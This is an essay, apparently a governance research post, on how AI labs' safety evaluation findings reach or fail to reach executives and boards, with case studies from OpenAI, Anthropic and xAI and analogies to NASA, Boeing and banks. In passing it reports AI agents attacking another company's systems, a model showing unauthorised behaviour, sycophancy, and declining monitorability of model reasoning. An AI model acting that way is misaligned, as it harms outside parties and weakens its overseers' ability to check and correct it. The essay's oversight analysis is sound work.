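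OpenAI's rules weakened the testers' position. Tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress and did not directly block a launch, so even a clear finding about the model's behaviour had less formal weight than a finding about bioweapons. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour as a possible reason to stop a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good. It also admitted publicly that the testers had noticed something important, which gave future testers some reason to raise their doubts.

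### Days instead of months

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing. City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, says testers sometimes had less than a week for a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this reckless and said the company should be getting more cautious. The Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources for reducing risks, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Other outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they all relied on the Financial Times, so these reports count as one piece of evidence.

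When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson referred it to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. The framework describes what OpenAI intends to test, so it could not show what testers had finished in the days they were given.

If the report is right, the failure occurred in the testing itself, because testers who run out of time skip tests or do them superficially. But shorter testing is not always worse, since automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks, and a minor update needs less testing than GPT-4, which was a large step beyond earlier models. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare the tests OpenAI planned for each model with those it completed.

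Even OpenAI's staff might have struggled to make that comparison. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them. An employee who does not know which tests the company promised cannot notice that one is missing. This could have happened without anyone intending it, and it resembles what Vaughan found at NASA.

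Some disagreements did reach senior executives. After Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that as chief technology officer she often had to settle arguments between cautious safety researchers and a more eager commercial team. Whether or not she decided well, when researchers can argue their case to a senior executive, their concerns reach that executive unfiltered.

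### What OpenAI's board was told

The most serious allegation of filtering concerns what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his board. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed new models and features before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later asked for the paperwork and learned that the committee had approved only one.

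Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote in a letter to Altman that the test was part of a new version of the Bing search engine. Microsoft denied the test, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The directors fired Altman in November 2023, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among their reasons. He returned within days, and Toner and two other directors lost their seats.

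Further testimony came in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. Murati testified by video that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety committee. When the lawyers asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Peters (2026) reports the same testimony in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

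Musk's lawyers went further and argued that Altman had released the model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review. According to a court report in Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, they asked David Schizer, a law professor they were paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that this was true. He said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the review was missed. Murati's testimony is much better evidence that Altman misinformed her than that the model wasn't reviewed.

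OpenAI has played down the incident with Murati. After a law firm reviewed the events of November 2023, the company announced in March 2024 that Altman would stay, but it published no full report. At the trial, its lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI took a better approach to safety than Musk's xAI. That opinion may well be correct, but it does not establish what Altman told the directors.

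These witnesses' accounts need the same caution as those of the German generals. Murati now runs a competing company, and McCauley and Toner lost a fight with Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk, who owns a rival, was using their testimony to attack Altman's credibility. But Murati was under oath, and she and Toner complained about different incidents, so a single misunderstanding is unlikely to explain both complaints. Altman's motives are harder to establish. According to TechCrunch, senior colleagues had complained that he avoided conflict, and a person who dislikes conflict can tell each side what it hopes to hear without any larger plan.

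The directors would have needed their own access to the committee's decisions, because the chief executive himself allegedly softened the news. Letting the evaluators report directly to him would not have helped.

### Results that restricted a release

Companies have also acted on worrying results. OpenAI had to use stronger safeguards for Astra after further tests raised its cybersecurity rating to "Critical" in September 2026. Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models because of what they can do. The first appeared in the spring of 2026 and found software exploits, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *OpenAI #16*. Anthropic did not release a model of that level for general use until June, and it still restricts access to the newest Mythos model, 5.2.

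In each case, evaluators found something alarming, the finding reached the people in charge, and they changed the release. This is good evidence that executives sometimes listen to warnings. It does not prove that they would listen to every one, because restricting a model costs less than withholding it, and Anthropic can still sell Mythos to security firms. A company would face a harder choice if, a week before a rival's launch, a test found a fault that no customer wanted, such as a habit of deceiving users.

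OpenAI's decision about GPT-4o was closer to that harder choice, and the company launched the model. Procedure may partly explain the difference. Companies had set thresholds and planned safeguards for hacking and biological weapons before they tested Astra and Mythos, whereas OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and no rule that would block a launch because of it. But the dangers were also very different. Executives would worry about a model that can break into computer networks even without a rule, but they would not worry about a slightly odd tone. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

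### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a hack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had asked METR, an outside evaluator, to audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

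OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reports in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said the dismissals were unrelated to the three raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. The three replied on 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and individual posts.

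| Employee | Work at OpenAI | The employee's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied why it was becoming harder to monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models | OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe | OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email; she had permission, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident |
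| Balesni | Evaluated models' alignment and worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable | He dealt with outsiders with his managers' knowledge and removed sensitive details first |

*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. The open letter, which is more cautious, describes the company's rules as unclear and says that "conduct that was considered normal last month" may now lead to dismissal. Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI developed some of its procedures during the Hugging Face investigation, so an employee could have broken a rule as the company understood it while following it in good faith as he understood it.

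Korbak had studied the decline in monitorability, meaning how well people can check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out. The result was unwelcome, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had publicly said much the same. The letter quotes him as saying that monitorability was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". This makes it less likely that OpenAI was punishing a technical finding, since an executive has little reason to fire someone for a conclusion the company's chief scientist has already announced. The executive might still object to how that person discussed it with outsiders.

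OpenAI's handling of other cases would be better evidence. Its explanation would look weak if several employees had shared similar material with METR and it had dismissed only those who had been most critical, but much stronger if it had dismissed people for the same breach in teams that had nothing to do with safety.

The dismissals may discourage reporting even if OpenAI was right, because evaluators who do not know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid anything similar. Korbak and colleagues say that their former coworkers have become afraid to speak, but the three have an interest in saying so, and a confidential survey of current employees would be more reliable. The letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which is some evidence of an open culture before the dismissals. However, signing a petition with 393 colleagues takes less courage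 than writing a report alone when it will delay a launch.

### Other complaints and departures

OpenAI had lost safety staff in a similar dispute before. In 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Aschenbrenner later gave his own version, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8* (2024). As in 2026, the stated offence was about the handling of information, not anyone's findings. Companies do have secrets worth protecting, and employees worried about safety have more reason than most to talk to outsiders, so it will often be hard to tell whether someone was dismissed for sharing information or for what they found.

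A former xAI engineer says the company fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok. He sued in a California court in June 2026, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). If he proves his claim, it would be a clear case of retaliation for a warning, though not necessarily for an evaluation result. The complaint contains only his side's allegations, so for now it is weak evidence of what happened.

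Musk's testimony in the OpenAI trial also raised doubts about how closely he follows xAI's testing. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that he admitted not knowing what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, and that OpenAI's lawyer confronted him about calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses". This evidence is only suggestive. Companies usually call these documents system cards or model cards, so an executive could read the results without knowing the term "safety cards". The insult was aimed at a rival's staff and does not show how he treats his own.

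A researcher named Coxon, who was not an evaluator, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning letter that drew more than 100 million views within days. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes Coxon's concern as AI escaping human control. That concern is about the technology and would stand even if Anthropic's executives read every evaluation carefully.

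### Punishment and reward

No public evidence shows that an executive at a leading AI company has punished an evaluator for an unwelcome test result. The dismissals of October 2026 come closest, because they involved people who evaluated models, but the dispute is about how those people handled information. The xAI case is an untested allegation from an engineer. OpenAI did overrule its testers in the GPT-4o episode, but nobody has reported that the company punished them, and it later said they had noticed something important.

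There is better evidence that OpenAI has favoured launching products over safety work. Jan Leike, who helped to lead its research on controlling advanced AI, said when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Fortune reported that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left in the few months up to that August. Some may have left for better jobs, and Leike was not a neutral witness, having just resigned in protest. But Campbell testified under oath to the same shift from research to products, and the reports of shortened testing are consistent with it.

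Campbell's departure shows how a company can lose cautious people without punishing anyone. In late 2024 OpenAI told her that it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI. According to Piedmont Exedra, the company let the team's members look for other jobs inside it. She left after finding none that would let her do the work she cared about. If this happens often, the employees who remain will tend to be comfortable with the company's priorities, and they may sincerely write more hopeful reports. Much of this selection would come from employees' own decisions to leave.

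Some appointments, however, are evidence against such pressure. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness, the work of measuring and reducing severe risks. Altman said this would help him sleep better, according to TechCrunch. He would probably not have hired from Anthropic if he wanted reassuring reports. But outsiders do not know whom he turned down, and they have sometimes not known who was in charge. In April 2025, for example, a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had for two months led the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do about dangerous results.

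There is also no public evidence that any company has paid or promoted an evaluator for a lenient result. A company can reward launches in general, through its share price and the prestige of working on a popular product, without anyone connecting a reward to a particular report. An evaluator there may feel strong pressure and still have no specific incident to complain about.

### Why outsiders see so few cases

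In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and asked the companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). About half signed anonymously. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, as the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

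Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. Confidentiality is a plausible reason, but readers cannot tell whether a signatory has damaging evidence that he or she is not allowed to share or only a general feeling of unease. Similarly, OpenAI may have good reasons not to describe the information that Korbak, Wang and Balesni allegedly mishandled, but outsiders cannot judge whether dismissal was fair without knowing what it was.

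Research that would make a company look bad can also go unpublished. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish work on the risks of very advanced AI. He told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. However, a company could edit what the public reads while its internal reports to the chief executive remained frank.

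Companies usually disclose the cases that they cannot hide or that make them look responsible. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after its users had seen the problem. Anthropic had to explain why it was keeping Mythos from ordinary customers, and citing caution made it look responsible. Murati's account of the safety committee became public because Musk sued, much as historians can read Kesselring's telegrams because Germany lost the war. Many of the known cases come from OpenAI partly because a boardroom revolt, a trial and several public resignations exposed far more of its internal arguments than outsiders have seen of Google's or Meta's. The smaller number of known cases elsewhere does not show that evaluators there are under less pressure.

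Filtering is the hardest failure to detect because, when it succeeds, company leaders don't know there is anything to ask about. If a manager removes a sentence from a draft, or an evaluator decides not to run a test whose result would cause trouble, there may be no record of what is missing, and the few people who know may think they did nothing wrong.

Suppose that outsiders eventually learn of one in every 20 suppressed findings. If AI companies had suppressed ten findings, there would be a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none had become public. If they had suppressed none, the chance would be 100%. The absence of a proven case therefore favours the innocent explanation, but by less than two to one.

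## Protecting the report inside the company

Since successful filtering leaves little trace, a company has to protect its evaluation reports in advance. Most protections work against only one kind of failure. For example, a rule that binds the chief executive to a test result does not help if someone has softened the result.

### Deciding in advance what a result will mean

To guard against leaders discounting the results, a company can write down, before testing, which score will count as dangerous and what it will do if a model gets that score. At that stage nobody knows which result will be convenient. The chief executive can still go against the result, but she has to break a rule to do so, and her colleagues will notice.

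OpenAI followed such a rule in August 2026. After a few days of striking test results from its model Astra, it concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its framework then required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The rule made the evaluators' task easier, because they only had to show that Astra might have reached a level OpenAI had already defined as dangerous.

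However, OpenAI had decided only some of the consequences in advance. Its 2025 framework required safeguards during the development of any Critical model, but OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had such a model. Astra reached the Critical threshold before the update was ready. By 19 August, the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and was still preparing the updated framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

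The easiest way to get around a fixed threshold is to change the test. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the tasks that its policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It thought the new tasks were better, and it soon stopped naming tests in its policy because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This is reasonable, since an outdated test can miss a new danger. But evaluators who choose a test after seeing the model can pick one that gives the result they want. A company could let them change tests freely until testing starts, then require them to report the score with and without each later change. In the invented office-network example, the chief executive would then have seen 56% as well as 47%.

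A company can also rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. One of its board members said the company no longer wanted to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Holden Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. This limits what any voluntary rule can achieve. But changing Anthropic's policy takes a board vote and a public notice, which gives some protection against an executive in a hurry to launch.

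### Getting more than a summary to the top

Filtering often happens when someone shortens a report, so the chief executive should be able to see the full results. She will not have time to read all 200 transcripts, but she can read some chosen at random. In the hospital example, the lenient head of evaluations set aside nine of the 12 failures. If she read 20 of the 200 transcripts, she would have a 62% chance of finding at least one of the nine, and could ask why he had not counted it. This would also help against selection, because it would expose a lenient standard that he sincerely believed in.

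The full results do not include tests that nobody ran. A list of the planned tests, showing which ones the team finished, would address this better than more transcripts would. A team could also hide something in thousands of pages of results.

Other employees can check the report too. Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lightly edited versions with the rest of its regular staff. If each of the 200 had a 1% chance of noticing an omission and speaking up, and they acted independently, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them would. In practice, each may assume that someone else has already complained. Until July 2026, all regular staff were entitled to the complete version, but Anthropic narrowed the group to protect sensitive information as the company grew.

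Attaching dissent to the summary makes it harder for a manager to hide a disagreement. Anthropic already sends colleagues' criticism up with its Risk Reports, but the drafters may also use it to improve the report, which is sensible but can still keep a serious objection from reaching leaders. A critic may drop the objection in return for a small change of wording, or it may sit among forty comments about formatting. It would be safer to let the critic write one page that no manager can edit, and to record whether she still objects when the report is final. Before the Challenger launch, Aldrich never learned that Thiokol's engineers still objected.

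None of this helps if the chief executive misinforms the board, as OpenAI's former directors say Altman did. Evaluators would then need to brief the directors without the chief executive, before the decision to launch. A chief executive could still get round this by calling the meeting after the launch, or by filling the board with people who trust the chief executive more than the evaluators.

Anthropic's employees can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and can choose who receives the report. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one possible recipient must be a director. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, although the board gets a quarterly update on all reports of possible breaches.

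### NASA after Columbia

After losing Columbia in 2003, NASA had to consider how far to separate safety from the rest of a programme. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found NASA's safety organisation struggling to maintain what remained of an earlier, stronger system. The board had expected to find that NASA had built a vigorous one after Challenger.

The board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. Board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick, a FlightGlobal journalist, that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, NASA's headquarters would fund the authority directly, and only the authority could waive technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. These powers correspond closely to the failures before Challenger,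 when the booster managers waived their own launch constraint and did not class the O-ring damage as an anomaly.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA for a detailed plan for this reform before the next flight and annual reports to Congress after that, so NASA could fly again before the reform was finished. By March 2004 NASA had set up an Engineering and Safety Center, which drew on experts from across the country to test and review programmes independently.

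Discovery flew in July 2005, after an outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the flight. The shuttle then shed a large piece of foam from a different part of its fuel tank, according to BTW Media, and NASA paused flights again to redesign it. The foam loss is weak evidence against the reform. Independent reviewers can stop a programme from explaining away a known problem, but they may not understand a new problem any better than the programme does.

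### Boeing's delegated inspectors

The technical authority was supposed to have its own budget. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets certain employees on Boeing's payroll approve work on the agency's behalf, even when a refusal would hurt Boeing. This arrangement tests whether employees can judge the products of the company that pays them.

Congress ordered an expert review of such arrangements in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, drew on seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Its report, which the FAA released in February 2024, found that some of the delegated employees doubted that Boeing's system for reporting safety concerns would protect them from retaliation.

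Boeing had already changed who managed these employees. The Air Current reported that the panel found this had "decreased opportunities for interference and retaliation", but that Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some employees said they did not get an expected pay increase after reporting safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Others said managers had treated them differently and sometimes reassigned them, according to CNN's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024).

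Boeing said it strictly prohibited retaliation. A missing raise can have several causes, and such accounts do not show how often managers punished anyone. But an inspector who only suspects retaliation may be more careful next time. The panel also found that Boeing and the FAA had overruled the delegated employees, so better protection would not have guaranteed that anyone followed their advice.

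The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Its administrator also cut Boeing's deadline for an action plan from six months to 90 days. A senator announced this in a statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website and said that interference was still occurring.

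An AI company could easily repeat Boeing's partial reform. Suppose an evaluator reports to the head of safety, but five colleagues rate her for her annual pay review. Four give her 8 out of 10, and a product manager whose launch she delayed gives her 3, which lowers her average from 8 to 7. If only people above 7.5 get large raises, she misses out because of a product manager who has no authority over her.

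The company could keep anyone whose launch she has assessed out of her performance review. It would also have to protect the head of safety, because if the chief executive sets his pay, the pressure may reach her through him. This arrangement reduces filtering from fear or ambition. It also reduces some selection, since the product team can no longer decide who gets promoted, but the head of safety could still promote people who think as he does.

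### How banks check their models

Banks use statistical models for decisions such as whom to lend to. At a large bank, the people who build such a model usually report to the business that will use it, while the people who check it report to the bank's risk managers. If the two groups disagree, each can take the disagreement to its own managers.

US regulators want these checkers to provide "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says this takes expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. Standing matters because a bank can ignore even completely independent critics.

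The definition dates from 17 April 2026, when the regulators replaced guidance that was 15 years old. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The old version listed "incentives, competence, and influence", according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new wording omits incentives, although it is hard to see how a checker could stay objective if a business manager set her bonus.

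According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, banks should normally check a model before first using it, but may use it sooner if they have an urgent business need and take other precautions. An AI company with a rival's launch a week away would probably consider its need urgent too. A trade blog, *OCC Bulletin 2011-12 and SR 11-7 Are Officially Rescinded* (2026), adds that regulators will not criticise banks merely for departing from the guidance. The guidance does not cover generative AI.

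There seems to be no public study of whether effective challenge leads banks to make better decisions. Such a study would be difficult, because a bank has little reason to publish a list of the bad models its checkers stopped.

### Two estimates and a record of accuracy

A chief executive who worries that she has picked a lenient evaluator can have two teams judge the same model. The teams should not see each other's results or know what she hopes to hear, and they should submit their reports at the same time. If both candidates in the hospital example had scored the tests, one would have reported 12 failures and the other three. She would have learned that the number of failures depended on whether the team counted attacks that took days of effort.

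A second team costs money, but it doesn't have to repeat all of the first team's work. It could rescore a random tenth of the transcripts and any test whose result came close to a threshold. The arrangement fails if the teams confer or rely on the same faulty data, or if the chief executive just picks the answer she prefers.

A leader can also score many forecasts, which is fairer than trusting whoever was right last, as Hitler tended to do. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. An evaluator does best on average by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes there is a 20% chance that outsiders will get round a safeguard within a month of launch, her expected score is 0.16 if she says 20% and about 0.18 if she says 5% to please her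 boss.

But it takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. If the true chance of an event is 20% each time, someone who always says 5% will still score better after four forecasts than someone who always says 20%, 41% of the time. After 50 forecasts, this falls to about 10%. A company that launches a few major models a year would therefore have to score smaller predictions, such as what the next round of tests will find.

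Evaluators could improve their scores by choosing easy questions, so someone else should write the questions. Warnings are also hard to score when the company acts on them, because once it repairs the model, nobody finds out what would have happened without the repair. The company could keep testing the unrepaired version in private, but it would learn only what its tests can detect.

### What the three companies have adopted

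By late 2026, Anthropic had the most detailed published rules for passing criticism up to company leaders, and OpenAI had the clearest link between test results and required safeguards. None of the three companies' frameworks contains a rule on how to pay evaluators or score their accuracy.

| Arrangement | Mainly guards against | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and consequences set before testing | Discounting | Partly: thresholds, but no fixed tests and few automatic consequences | Mostly: leaders judge whether a model has crossed a threshold | Partly: staff can change an alert threshold |
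| Direct line to the board | Filtering | Partly: the board normally gets the report after the decision | Partly: a board committee can demand reports | Not specified |
| Pay outside the product team's control | Filtering and selection | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Dissent attached to the report | Filtering | Yes | Partly: the company records the advisory group's reasoning | Not specified |
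| Two separate internal estimates | Selection | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Access to full results | Filtering | Partly: at least 200 employees see the complete report | Partly: employees can ask for a summary | Not specified |
| Scoring past accuracy | Selection | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's chief executive can set aside most of its internal checks. He or someone he designates makes every final launch decision. The company's leadership also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This rule is reasonable because a committee should not be able to block a launch by failing to meet, but it also lets the chief executive skip the committee. Only the board can then reverse his decision, once it learns of it.

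Anthropic's chief executive has less freedom on paper, because he shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. But if he can replace the officer at will, the officer's agreement may be a weak check. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must give their approval when the argument about rivals' models is important enough, but the policy does not give them the job of judging when it is. The chief executive and the officer, whom this rule is meant to restrain, could therefore conclude that it does not apply.

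At Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026). This may be the "governance function" that the company's safety framework mentions but does not identify, though the forum's name alone does not show who sits on it or who could overrule it.

A company can also act on a warning when no published threshold forces it to. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This suggests that a company will delay a launch over a fault no customer wants, and it is better evidence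 of that than the restrictions on Mythos. However, OpenAI had a reason to look cautious, because it announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, says that developers should have to document a model's safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If OpenAI adopts this as a firm rule, evaluators will be able to object well before anyone announces a launch date. For now, the company calls its proposals early guidelines.

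### The problem of false alarms

If a company pays people for raising alarms, they will raise too many. Even an insulated evaluator with a fixed salary may become too cautious, because others will blame her for a disaster she missed but not for an unnecessary delay.

Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw. The ordinary team catches 180 of them and raises 80 false alarms. A team with a reason to be cautious lowers its standard for raising an alarm, so it catches 196 but raises 400 false alarms. When this team raises an alarm, the chance that the model is flawed is 33%, compared with 69% for the ordinary team. The company delays 320 more sound models to catch 16 more flawed ones, or 20 sound models for each extra flawed one.

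That could still be worthwhile if one flawed launch does more harm than 20 delays. But the chief executive may lose patience. If she overrules half of the cautious team's warnings at random, she will stop only 98 flawed models, compared with the 180 she would stop by heeding every warning from the ordinary team. Rewarding alarms can therefore reduce filtering but increase discounting so much that the company ends up less safe.

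The remedy is to avoid paying for alarms as such. Levitt and Snyder's contract rewards an early warning less than a success, and an accuracy score penalises false alarms as well as missed dangers. Evaluators can also report a probability instead of just a warning. If a delay costs $20 million and launching a flawed model costs $400 million, including harm to the public, the company should delay whenever the chance of a flaw is above 5%. A chief executive who is told the chance is 8% can therefore decide to delay. If the evaluator reports only "warning" or "no warning", he has already chosen the cutoff for her, and it may be the wrong one.

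### Separate teams and the final decision

Evaluators who work apart from the people who build a model may not know how it works or hear about changes to it. They may also lose influence, because executives listen to colleagues they see every day. This is a strong argument against complete separation. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a disputed reorganisation that illustrates the choice between a separate team and evaluators within existing teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but confirmed that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

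Specialists in each field may notice more than a general team would. But Constantin points out that no single team now sees all of a model's risks, and every team can miss one that falls between two fields. Much depends on Jain, who could combine the specialists' findings. NASA's Engineering and Safety Center suggests a compromise, in which a small central team borrows experts from elsewhere, who report to it during a review. This protects the experts only if their usual managers can't punish them when they return.

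Even if a company insulates its evaluators well, someone has to weigh the danger of a launch against its benefits, and evaluators are not necessarily good at that. Giving them a veto would also put more pressure on their estimates. If a product team could prevent a delay only by changing the evaluators' minds, it would try harder to change them, and evaluators who wanted a particular decision could skew their numbers to get it.

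The chief executive or the board should keep the final decision but be accountable for it. A chief executive who overrules the evaluators could be required to write down their estimate, her reasons and any extra precautions, sign the document, and send it to the board before the launch. In an emergency, she could act first and send it within a day. Under this rule, if Altman did tell Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety committee, he would have had to put that in writing, and the directors could have checked with the lawyers.

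## Outside evaluators, regulators and whistleblower law

An outside assessor has no manager inside the company, but the company may still choose and pay the assessor and decide whether to hire them again. Auditors worked on these terms in Gujarat, a state in western India, where from 1996 highly polluting plants had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested whether auditors would report differently if the plants did not hire them.

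The existing system had strict rules. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. But auditors and plants both told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for about $200 to $300, less than it usually cost to take the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless and barely reviewed them.

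The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat the auditor's measurements, with a one-in-five chance of checking any given reading.
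- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the agency's.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. The agency checked a sample of these plants and found that 29% of the audits falsely put pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very low readings would have. Under the new arrangements, the rate of false readings was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, presumably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them and could now trust the audits.

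Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully about the plants that had not hired them. Their reports therefore changed with the source of their income, and the false ones did not come only from a few dishonest firms.

The researchers cannot say which of the four changes mattered most, although they found some evidence, outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also warn that the result may not hold in other industries. A second laboratory can retest a factory's waste water, but no similar measurement can settle whether an AI model would deceive its developers, so a lenient assessor of AI models would be harder to catch.

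### METR's staff at Anthropic

AI companies used to let outsiders test a nearly finished model shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing the final model also reveals little about how a company monitors the models it uses internally.

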